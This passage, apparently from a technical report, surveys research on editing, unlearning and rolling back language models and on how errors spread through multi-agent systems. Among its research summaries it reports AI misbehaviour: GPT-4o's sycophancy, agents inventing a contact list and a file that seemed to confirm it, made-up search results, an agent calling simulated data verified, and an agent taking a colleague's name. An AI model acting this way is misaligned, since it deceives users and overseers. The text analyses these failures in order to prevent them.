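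The correlations are high partly because the researchers deliberately chose pairs with disturbances ranging from tiny to very large. Such pairs are easier to rank correctly than a random sample, where most disturbances may be similar in size. The test also measured how far scores moved, which doesn't always change the answer. Still, CLaRE can flag pairs of facts that a person would never think to check. Baser and colleagues illustrate the problem with an update to a political fact that changes what the model says about music.

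Shared wording is one reason unrelated facts can have similar activations. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect after edits with AlphaEdit. For each edit, the researchers wrote prompts about other subjects, some reusing the wording of the edited prompt and others asking for the same kind of information in different words. In the Malaysia example, these might be "The capital of Portugal is" and "Portugal's government sits in the city of". An ideal edit would affect neither prompt.

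The edit changed the most probable next token for 56.6% of the prompts with shared wording and for 49.3% of the reworded ones. Shared wording made a modest difference, but the larger problem is how often the reworded prompts changed. A different top token isn't always a wrong answer, since the model may have begun the same answer differently. But the edit also moved about half of the probability from some of the leading candidates to others, which is a large shift for facts it was not meant to change. Rizwan and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a repair include prompts that look like the edited one but ask for something else.

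### What happens after many edits

Early editing methods could ruin a model after a series of edits and occasionally after a single one. In 2024 Gupta and other researchers published a revised version of ROME to prevent such collapses. Newer methods can usually make dozens of edits safely, but damage still builds up.

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied edits that stop a model from reciting text it has memorised, such as the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. Switching off the neurons involved often fails. Their method instead leaves each neuron's activation alone and changes what the neuron adds to the running sum, so that this contribution no longer favours the memorised word. They made 100 such repairs to OLMo-7B without restoring the original weights in between, then repeated the series in two other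 orders.

The table compares their method with an earlier one, REVS, using results averaged over the three orders. The undamaged model's perplexity was 16.59. A text counts as recoverable if the model still reproduces most of it in at least one of 21 attempts.

| Method | Rise in perplexity after 50 repairs | Rise after 100 repairs | Texts still recoverable after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, up to 5 changes per text | 1.30 | 52.88 | 3.7% |
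| New method, up to 20 changes per text | 3.21 | 255.17 | 0.3% |
| REVS | 0.98 | 2.10 | 26.0% |

The method that removed the most text also did the most damage. With up to five changes per text, 100 repairs did about 40 times as much harm as 50. If the side effects simply added up, they would have done about twice as much. The same 100 repairs raised perplexity by 1.51 in one order and by 107.65 in another. This suggests that some repairs interact badly, which an engineer would miss by testing each one on a fresh copy of the model.

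General tests can also miss the damage from a single repair. One repair, which made up to five changes per text, altered scores on such tests by less than 0.4 percentage points. Hakimi and colleagues then tested the repaired model on unrelated sentences whose correct next word was one the repair had suppressed. The model now got 19.3% of these wrong with up to five changes per text, and 53.3% with up to 20. A model repaired with REVS got 4.1% wrong.

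A repair's success is just as easy to overestimate. After separate repairs with REVS, the model still recited 12.6% of the texts when it always chose its most probable token, but 32.0% were recoverable in 21 attempts that included random sampling. For the new method with up to five changes, the figures were 14.5% and 24.5%, so REVS did better on the easier test but worse on the harder one. Hakimi and colleagues claim only that their edits make the text harder to produce, and that the information may still be in the model. On two of the three other models they tried, both much smaller, REVS suppressed far more text than the new method.

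### Small repairs to a skill

Changing a small fraction of a model's weights can sometimes repair a whole skill. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a leading language model examined a small one that kept repeating itself while reasoning. The leading model changed 131,072 of the small model's weights, about 0.016% of the total, and the small model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Nobody compared this with random changes of the same size, so it's unclear how much the improvement depended on choosing the right weights. The result still counts against the strict form of the premise, because the change removed a serious fault without retraining.

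Koltcov's team gave an AI agent a similar job, with better controls. The agent could change the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model and measure the result up to 50 times. One goal was to increase the overlap between the symbols in the model's solutions to differential equations and those in a set of reference answers. By changing at most 0.0084% of the weights, the agent raised the overlap score by 24% to 32% for one type of equation and roughly doubled it for another. The score rose because the changes made the model write its formulas in the same style as the reference answers, but the share of correct solutions didn't improve.

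On another task, naming the emotion expressed in a comment, the agent's edits did improve the skill, raising the score from 0.10 to between 0.40 and 0.45, where 1 is perfect. This score measured the skill directly, so the agent could raise it only by improving the skill. The quality of a repair therefore depends on the test that guides it, and a test of the target skill does not measure what else the edit has changed.

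### Training a part that can be removed

Developers can decide before training where a model will keep certain knowledge, rather than edit whatever arrangement training produces. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this with a method they call selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every transformer block for one subject and switch it off after training. The method is intended to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, but they tested it on ordinary biology.

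The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia, in which biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each block, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons. The training rules for each article depended on how a classifier had labelled it.

| Article | Parts the model uses to predict the text | Parts that training updates |
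|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| No label | All | All |

The researchers left 90% of the non-biology articles unlabelled, because developers can't classify everything reliably. Some of these articles still contain biology, and most of that knowledge seems to end up in the reserved part even though training doesn't force it there. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, biological text produces larger gradients in it, so training changes it more. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers mixed 144 million Spanish tokens into the unlabelled text. The rest of the model learned about as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000.

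After the researchers switched off the reserved part, the model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained without them. On general subjects, it performed like an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation. On related subjects such as medicine and chemistry, it did better than a model trained without any articles on those subjects, but worse than one whose training left out only the biology articles.

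The knowledge was also hard to restore. When Shilov and colleagues retrained the model on biology, it needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model's performance, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. RMU is a common method for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject by pushing its activations for that subject in a random direction. After RMU, the knowledge came back in 50 steps, which suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. All of these models were tiny by current standards, and the team measured only how well they predicted text.

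### Why putting knowledge in one place isn't enough

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) had earlier found that a similar method failed. The study trained a model on 20,000 children's stories and on 100 others repeated 128 times, so that the model memorised them. The repeated stories could update only a reserved group of neurons, and the other stories could update only the remaining ones. Removing the reserved neurons, which was meant to delete only the memorised stories, made the model worse at predicting new stories, and the damage increased with longer training. Even before the removal, this model predicted new stories less well than an ordinary one, because most of its neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories.

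The damage occurs because the two groups of neurons adapt to each other. Suppose the correct output for some text is 10, and the reserved neurons already contribute 4 whenever the model runs. Training then adjusts the other neurons to contribute 6. Removing the reserved neurons leaves an output of 6 instead of 10, even though each group has learned only from its own examples. Restricting which weights an example can change doesn't stop the rest of the model from depending on those weights.

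To prevent this, training has to make the rest of the model work without the reserved part. Selective gradient masking does this when it switches off the reserved part for articles labelled as other subjects. Ghosal and colleagues instead let every story update a large group of shared neurons and gave each story its own selection from a smaller pool, called memorisation sinks. Each sink is inactive for most stories, so the shared neurons can't come to depend on it. With the sinks removed, models of up to 1.7 billion weights predicted new text about as well as ordinary ones. However, removing the sinks closed only somewhat more than half of the gap between how well the models predicted memorised stories and new ones.

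The same study also shows why it is hard to remove something from a model that wasn't prepared for removal. The researchers had an ordinary model memorise either natural stories or random strings of tokens, then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible. Removing random strings damaged the model less than removing stories. Stories share grammar and vocabulary with the other text the model has learned, and the researchers proved in a simplified network that training is biased towards reusing such shared features. A learned fault that looks like normal behaviour may be similarly hard to remove.

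### Adding removable experts to a finished model

Selective gradient masking requires training a model from the beginning, which is extremely expensive for a large one. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, moved knowledge within finished mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, works in four steps:

1. Find the experts in each layer that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text. Copy eight of them to make new experts, and weaken the originals.
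2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, general text has to do without them, and the router learns to send each kind to the right place.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply a mild form of RMU to the weights that remain.

The team tested REX on three models with at least 26 billion weights each, once for biological knowledge and once for computer-security knowledge. The table compares the original and final models. Guessing would score about 25% on the hazardous-knowledge test. MMLU is an exam covering many academic subjects, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

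| Model and knowledge removed | Hazardous knowledge | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% → 32.4% | 82.4% → 77.2% | 85.8% → 83.3% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% → 29.6% | 85.0% → 81.0% | 87.1% → 83.8% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% → 33.6% | 74.3% → 68.7% | 71.4% → 66.0% |
| Qwen3.5, security | 57.6% → 28.2% | 82.4% → 80.7% | 85.8% → 83.2% |
| Intern-S2, security | 58.9% → 26.3% | 85.0% → 84.1% | 87.1% → 83.9% |
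| Gemma 4, security | 50.8% → 29.4% | 74.3% → 71.9% | 71.4% → 53.6% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise a smaller loss for Qwen3.5, of 2.9 points on MMLU when biology was removed. That figure compares the final model with the same model just before deletion, and preparing the model for deletion had already lowered its score by another 2.3 points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline. Someone who wants to remove dangerous biology may accept a model that knows less about medicine, but knowledge of the two evidently overlaps a good deal. Gemma's drop of 17.8 points in school mathematics is harder to explain, since arithmetic has no obvious connection with hacking, though further general training restored most of the loss.

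Deleting the new experts removed only some of the hazardous biology knowledge. Without the last step, Qwen3.5 still scored 62.9% on that subject, so a lot of the knowledge had stayed in the older experts and in the attention parts, which REX doesn't retrain. But the new experts did hold the knowledge that the final model lacked, since putting them back, with no other change, raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%.

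REX also resisted later training better than other methods did. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material removed. After ordinary RMU, this fine-tuning raised the biology score from 44.1% to 78.3%, almost its level before RMU. With REX, the score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. But the team had put the hazardous experts back during the fine-tuning, so that they would absorb anything related to biology, and deleted them again at the end. When the team fine-tuned the model without those experts, the score rose to 63.0%. People who download a public model don't have the deleted experts, so 63.0% is probably a better guide to what their own fine-tuning would restore.

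The premise that no behaviour can be repaired alone is therefore too strong as a claim about all possible networks. With suitable training, developers can make some knowledge largely removable, with modest and measurable drawbacks. But they need to know in advance what they will want to remove and have plenty of examples of it in text. Shilov's and Jin's teams both removed knowledge of a subject, which is easy to recognise in text. If nobody expected a fault, no part of the network will have been reserved for it. Engineers could in principle apply REX after discovering such a fault, but no one has yet shown that it can isolate a tendency such as dishonesty, which may appear in text on any subject.

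### Returning to an earlier version

When engineers can't isolate a fault, they can withdraw the whole model and go back to a saved copy that predates the fault, even if they don't know which weights are responsible. A training run can similarly return to a checkpoint after a hardware error.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) adds that it supported delusions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

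OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation), which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

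Tests before release had not revealed the fault. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Rolling back the update removed the sycophancy it had added, along with all its other changes. The update was also meant to make better use of users' feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and to include more recent data. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the changes were supposed to make the model feel more intuitive and effective across many tasks. The rollback took away any such benefits and brought back any faults the update had corrected. OpenAI hasn't published figures for either, so nobody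 outside the company can tell how much worse the rollback made the model in other ways.

Restoring an old version also can't remove a fault that version already had. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. If a model acquires a false belief in the earliest stage of training, every later copy has it too.

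Restoring the old version gave OpenAI time to look for the cause, but the company couldn't fix the problem by repeating the update, as engineers can after a hardware error. The computers had followed their instructions correctly, so the same steps would probably have produced the same flattery. One possible cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. But OpenAI's early assessment was that several of the changes may have contributed, and that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. To recover the useful ones, engineers would have to train new combinations and test each combination as a whole.

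## How errors pass between models in pipelines and agent teams

Engineers who repair or replace a model also have to consider the other models that use its output. In a self-driving car, for example, a pedestrian detector may depend on a separate model that estimates distances. Errors pass between such models even though the boundary between them resembles a software interface and engineers can read everything that crosses it. Correcting an error in one model can also cause a new error in the other.

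### Entanglement

Models are entangled when each depends on the exact behaviour of the others, including their errors, so that changing one affects the rest. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues, 2015) sums this up as "changing anything changes everything". The principle also applies to the inputs of a single model. If the distribution of one input changes, retraining may change how much the model relies on all the others. For example, a model that estimates house prices from floor area and number of rooms will probably rely more on the number of rooms if it is retrained on less accurate area measurements.

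Suppose one model always overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 10%, so that it reports 100 metres as 110. A second model has learned to divide this estimate by 1.1, so its own figure is correct. An engineer then fixes the first model. It now reports 100, but the second model still divides by 1.1 and reports 90.9. The division had masked the first model's error, and it became an error itself once the first model was fixed. Something similar happened when Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround and uncovered a second bug.

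The risk is greater when different organisations maintain the models. Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues noted in *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) that building on an outside model makes a system depend on something that may change over time. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a review of 60 studies by Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, concludes that many such weaknesses stay hidden and spread through tightly coupled systems.

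### Improvements that make the system worse

Retraining the second model would solve the distance problem, because the model would learn to stop dividing by 1.1. But retraining isn't always enough, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail*. They call an improvement self-defeating if it makes a model better on its own test but makes a later model worse, even after engineers have retrained every later model on the new outputs.

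Engineers commonly train the models in a pipeline separately. A cloud company may supply one of the models, another may need retraining every few hours, and a single model may supply its output to hundreds of others. Unlike a well-designed software module, a learned model rarely has a specification of what it must do, so the models after it adapt to whatever it produces.

To explain how an improvement can backfire, Wu and colleagues compare the later model's expected error with the lowest error that any system could achieve on the same task. They split the difference into three parts:

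excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

- **Upstream error** remains even if the later model makes the best possible use of what it receives. It grows when the improvement removes information that the later model needs. Suppose the first model learns to tell cats from dogs, and a later model uses its internal description of each picture to identify breeds of dog. An update that gives all dogs almost the same description may help with the first task and ruin the second.
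- **Approximation error** arises because the later model can express only certain rules. In one example, the first model places each item on a plane, and the later model has to separate two classes with a straight line. The improved model places the items more accurately, but their true arrangement calls for a curved boundary, so the straight line makes more mistakes than before.
- **Estimation error** arises because training data are limited. In another example, the later model can draw curves but has only six labelled items to learn from. After the improvement, the best curve is more complicated, and six items are too few to find it.

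A model that receives the outputs of two others is also subject to what Wu and colleagues call compatibility error, which arises because the best version of one upstream model depends on what the other does. Suppose two models estimate the same distance, and their errors vary unpredictably but are always equal and opposite. Each is typically wrong by 10 metres, but their average is exactly right. An engineer then replaces the first with a better model, whose errors are typically 5 metres and unrelated to those of the second. The best weighted average now gives the new model a weight of 0.8 and the old one 0.2, and it is typically wrong by √(0.8² × 5² + 0.2² × 10²), or about 4.5 metres. The replacement has halved the first model's error but raised the system's error from zero to about 4.5 metres, and retraining the downstream model to use different weights cannot recover the lost accuracy.

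Beyond constructed examples, Wu and colleagues also found the effect in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in pairs of camera images. Improving one model often helps the models after it, but the only way to be sure is to test the whole system again.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Language models can also pass text to one another. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it repeatedly plan a step, carry it out with tools such as a web browser, and read the result. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and exchange messages. An agent that receives a false statement may build on it, just as a single model may build on a wrong token it produced earlier.

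Long tasks need very reliable steps. If a task takes 100 steps and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Saltzer and Kaashoek applied the same formula to systems of many components. Catching and correcting four of every five errors lowers the error rate per step from 1% to 0.2% and raises the chance of success to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

These figures hold only if every step is necessary and any uncorrected error ruins the result, although in practice many errors do no harm. The checker must also make its corrections before the next step uses the output, and never spoil correct work. If the checker also ruined one correct step in 500, the chance of success would drop from 82% to 67%.

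The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Suppose that nine tasks in ten are easy and never go wrong, while in the tenth each step fails 10% of the time. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but at least 90% of tasks now succeed without any checking. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how a chain will perform unless one also knows how the errors cluster and how often later steps correct them.

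### Whether later agents correct an error

Three studies from 2026 examined how agents handle one another's errors in quite different situations, and their results appear to disagree. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), errors shrank as answers passed along chains of three agents. In *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a single planted error reached every agent in five of six systems. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found that the error had usually passed through five stages, or hops, between its origin and the visible failure.

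| Study | Origin of the errors | Work the agents did | Runs studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | Answered the same question in turn | Successes and failures |
| Xie and colleagues | A false claim from the researchers | Filled different roles in a shared task | Successes and failures |
| Wang and colleagues | Mostly the agents' own decisions and inventions | Used tools to answer questions or write programs | Failures only |

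Jamshidi's agents were well placed to correct mistakes. They answered questions on ten general-knowledge subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and each later agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, which it could check against its own knowledge. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored how poorly each was supported, using a set of reference facts and a language model as judge. A score of 0 would mean that every claim was fully supported. Over 250 three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

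Of the claims the researchers followed from one agent to the next, the second agent corrected 35.2%, weakened 19.4%, deleted 11.4%, left 21.3% unsupported and made 7.3% worse. It also distorted or needlessly removed 3.8% that had been right. Deleting a doubtful claim improves the score for unsupported claims without adding any correct information, and factual accuracy fell slightly along the chain, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single model that could consult retrieved documents was more accurate than the chain but scored worse on unsupported claims.

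Part of the improvement also came from the choice of models. The average scores for the three models match those for the three positions, so GPT-5.3 must always have gone first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B last. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, the final score ranged from 0.263 with Llama last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. Even 0.338 is well below the 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored when it went first, so a model seems to make fewer unsupported claims when it can revise earlier answers.

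In Xie's main experiment, by contrast, the agents had little to check the error against. The researchers gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and the other agents couldn't tell from general knowledge whether it had. The error also spread through the systems that included an agent to review the work.

The wording of the claim also mattered. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim into the messages between agents. On its own, the claim affected the final result in at most about 12% of runs for nearly every combination of system and task, but in 46.7% of runs for one system on mathematical problems. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy, it affected at least 85% of runs in five of the six systems. Agents can evidently reject many bare falsehoods, but they are much less likely to reject one that looks like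 an instruction they should follow.

### Where an error enters and how long it stays

The connections between agents also affect how far an error spreads. Xie and colleagues assume that each agent that repeats a false claim has a probability *β* of getting a given reader to adopt it in one round. If these chances are independent, *k* such agents succeed with probability

1 − (1 − *β*)^*k*

In teams where every agent read every other agent's messages, the best-fitting value of *β* was 0.37. At that value, a reader would accept the claim 37% of the time if one agent repeated it and 75% of the time if three did.

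Some agents also drop the claim, and *δ* is the share that do so in each round. A claim that few agents hold tends to grow if *βρ* is greater than *δ*, where *ρ* measures how much the connections allow messages to circulate. If *n* agents all read one another, *ρ* is *n* − 1. For five agents, *βρ* would be 0.37 × 4, or 1.48, which is far above the fitted *δ* of 0.025. In a one-way chain, *ρ* is zero because no message returns to an earlier agent. The formula then predicts no sustained growth, but an error can still travel from one end of the chain to the other, as it did step by step in the two chain-shaped systems.

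In a star-shaped system, a supervisor exchanges messages with all the workers. Xie and colleagues tested two such systems, and in both, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent. When the error began with a worker, the infection rate was only 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other. The supervisor can thus contain a worker's error by not repeating it, but no other agent can block the supervisor's own errors before they reach the workers.

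Errors can persist through shared files after the conversation has moved on. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Claude created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Mixing models from different companies, which is supposed to reduce shared blind spots, didn't prevent this.

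Correcting an error early leaves less faulty work to undo. In one of Xie's tests, the agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of faulty work when the correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. This is partly because the measure counts the faulty work done before the correction. The AI Village case suggests that agents may also be less willing to accept a late correction, but Xie's result doesn't show this.

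### What failed runs can show

Wang's study can't show how often agents correct errors, because it includes only runs that failed. If agents made 1,000 errors that would ruin a task and corrected 900, a study of failed runs would include only the other 100, and readers might conclude that agents never correct anything. For the same reason, the median of five hops describes how far an error travels when no agent stops it, and doesn't show how many errors stop after one or two.

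The study does contain a hint that agents repair some of their errors. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure later in 11 of them. In most of those 11, the agents had repaired the mistake that people had marked, and a different fault caused the failure.

Failed runs are more useful for learning what might have prevented the failure. The fault typically entered early, 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent with adequate information, and in 26% an agent had made something up, such as the result of a search it never performed. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 of those 68 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged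 the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent whose job was to verify gym distances noted that the distances were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because a language model (Claude) did the annotation and nobody has checked a sample by hand. In the runs that had a human label for the origin, Claude's choice was within one step of it 59% of the time. The two labels are for slightly different questions, so they wouldn't be expected to match perfectly.

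One finding came from a text search of the original records and doesn't rely on Claude's judgement. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the collection, the model provider's content filter returned an error, which stopped the supervising agent and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the supervisor in 21 of the 25. An engineer who trusted those labels would have tried to fix a model, although the fault was in ordinary code.

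### Structured handoffs and checks on claims

Some errors arise because an agent guesses at information missing from a message. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel for a conference. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary, but the request never mentioned the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city.

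With a structured handoff, the chatbot has to fill in a form with a field for each of these details. The booking agent finds two fields empty, stops, and asks for the missing information. A simple program can detect empty fields at the handoff. Reid and colleagues consider structured handoffs one of the most effective ways to prevent errors from spreading, though the form doesn't help if an agent enters a plausible but wrong value.

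Catching wrong values requires evidence, and the agents already had some in most of the failed runs. According to Wang's annotations, an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have detected the problem in 74% of runs. Checking an agent's beliefs against the state of files or web pages could have done so in 43%. Recording the source of every stored fact would have helped in 38%, and was the most direct remedy for many fabrications, since a made-up fact has no source to record. These figures are judgements about what might have worked, because nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place.

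But detecting an error isn't enough. An agent, tool or checker detected a problem in 31% of the failed runs, but no response completely removed the faulty information. For instance, a supervisor might see that the agents were stuck in a loop and choose a different next action, but keep the false belief that had caused the loop, which would then return in another form.

Xie and colleagues measured how much it helps to block an error after detecting it. Their program sits between the agents and divides each message into separate claims. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed, and treats the claim in one of three ways:

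1. If the record supports the claim, the program passes it on.
2. If the record contradicts the claim, the program returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a correction.
3. If the record does neither, the program either checks the claim against outside evidence or passes it on with a warning, depending on how much checking the operator wants to pay for.

With the lightest setting, 88% of runs produced a usable result free of the planted error, and with the strictest setting 93% did, compared with 32% when the agents only reviewed their own work. The lightest setting used about 21,000 tokens per successful run and the strictest used 58,000, compared with 13,000 for self-review. When the researchers switched off the blocking step but kept the checks, only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, hardly more than the 2.2% with no protection. The program used a knowledge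 base that the researchers had built, so it may do worse on subjects that lack one.

### Redoing only the affected work

Once an error has spread, the simplest remedy is to restore the agents to an earlier state and run them again. Wang and colleagues estimate that this would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have followed the same instructions again.

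Restoring the agents also can't undo their effects on the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting its memory would have ended the wait, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

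A more selective repair requires a record of which results depend on which others. A spreadsheet keeps such a record, so when somebody changes one cell, it recalculates only the cells that depend on it. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. Before a task begins, the Dittany program works out which results the task needs, what conditions each must meet and which results feed into others. It then checks each result as it arrives.

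In one example, a user wants a seven-day trip for five people on a budget of $3,000. One agent chooses the cities, a second finds places to stay and transport, and a third puts the itinerary together. The third agent combines $2,880 of accommodation with $720 of transport, for a total of $3,600. Each price is correct, so a check on any single result would find nothing wrong, but Dittany's check on the total finds that the trip is over budget.

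The program keeps the route and the transport, which leaves $2,280 for accommodation. None of the places already found is both cheap enough and suitable for a family, so asking the third agent to try again would be pointless. Dittany instead adds a new accommodation search, which finds a suitable option at $1,980. The revised trip costs $2,700, and the agents don't have to redo the route or the transport.

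Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 9,000 tasks in 30 existing applications. The table compares it with the unmodified applications, with a method that returns to a checkpoint and repeats everything after it, and with two reduced versions of Dittany.

| Method | Tasks completed correctly | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.0% | 318 |
| Return to a checkpoint | 58.2% | 431 |
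| Dittany, correcting single steps only | 52.5% | 326 |
| Dittany, revising dependent work only | 69.2% | 451 |
| Dittany, both | 84.8% | 375 |

Rerunning everything after a checkpoint used over a third more tokens than doing nothing and hardly improved the results. Correcting single steps without looking at what depended on them made the results worse. The full program corrected the most tasks and used fewer tokens than the version that could only revise dependent work, because it could fix small problems where they arose.

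Dittany still missed about a fifth of the runs that contained a failure, and about 12% of its alarms were false. It also failed on 431 tasks that the unmodified applications had completed correctly, though some of these failures may reflect ordinary variation between runs. Accuracy fell in four of the 30 applications. Dittany uses a language model to work out what each task requires, and if it overlooks a requirement, it can approve a faulty result and reuse it elsewhere.

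A record of dependencies saves work only if most results depend on few others. In the travel example, the search for accommodation doesn't affect the choice of cities, so the cities can stay. In Jamshidi's chains, each agent read everything the earlier ones had written, and correcting the first answer would have meant redoing all the others. Engineers who want to keep repairs small therefore have to limit in advance what each agent reads.

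## Checks, redundant models and fallbacks around a learned component

The program that Xie and colleagues placed between agents could block a false claim because it had a record of facts to compare the claim with. Any other software around a model also needs a standard to check outputs against. Nobody can say what a typical activation should be, which is one premise of the argument against containment, but people can often describe a correct output at least in part. The more complete that description is, the more of the model's errors a conventional program can stop before they reach the rest of the system.

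### What different checks catch

Suppose a company has ordered 20 chairs at $40 each. The supplier has only 12 in stock, so it invoices the company for 12, which comes to $528 with 10% tax. A language model reads the invoice and reports the quantity and the total, and an ordinary program applies three checks before paying. The format check requires both values to be numbers. The range check requires a total between $0 and $5,000. The consistency check requires the total to equal the quantity times the agreed price, plus tax, and the quantity to be no larger than the number ordered.

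| Model's answer | Format | Range | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dozen" chairs, $528 | Fails | | |
| 12 chairs, $52,800 | Passes | Fails | |
| 12 chairs, $582 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 20 chairs, $880 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 12 chairs, $528 (correct) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The answer of 20 chairs passes every check and would cost the company $352. A model could easily give this answer if its prompt included the order and it copied the quantity. The consistency check would then be comparing the order with itself. Requiring the quantity to match the order would make matters worse, because the program would reject the correct answer and still accept the wrong one. A warehouse worker's count of the delivered chairs would expose the error, since the count doesn't depend on the order or the model.

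Developers can guarantee the format of a model's output by allowing only tokens that fit it, but this does not improve the content. Range checks can catch large hardware errors but are much less useful against learned mistakes, because training favours outputs that resemble correct ones, so a wrong answer tends to look normal.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof can cover far more. If somebody states a requirement in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can confirm that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps and the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The model's mistakes in looking for a proof waste time but stay contained. The checker itself is a small program, and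 engineers have verified its code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes formal proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these test programs that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test individually. The work took a few weeks.

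The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is too much text for people to review, but a proof checker can check it for them. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. One, in the library libexpat, allowed certain inputs to overflow an area of memory.

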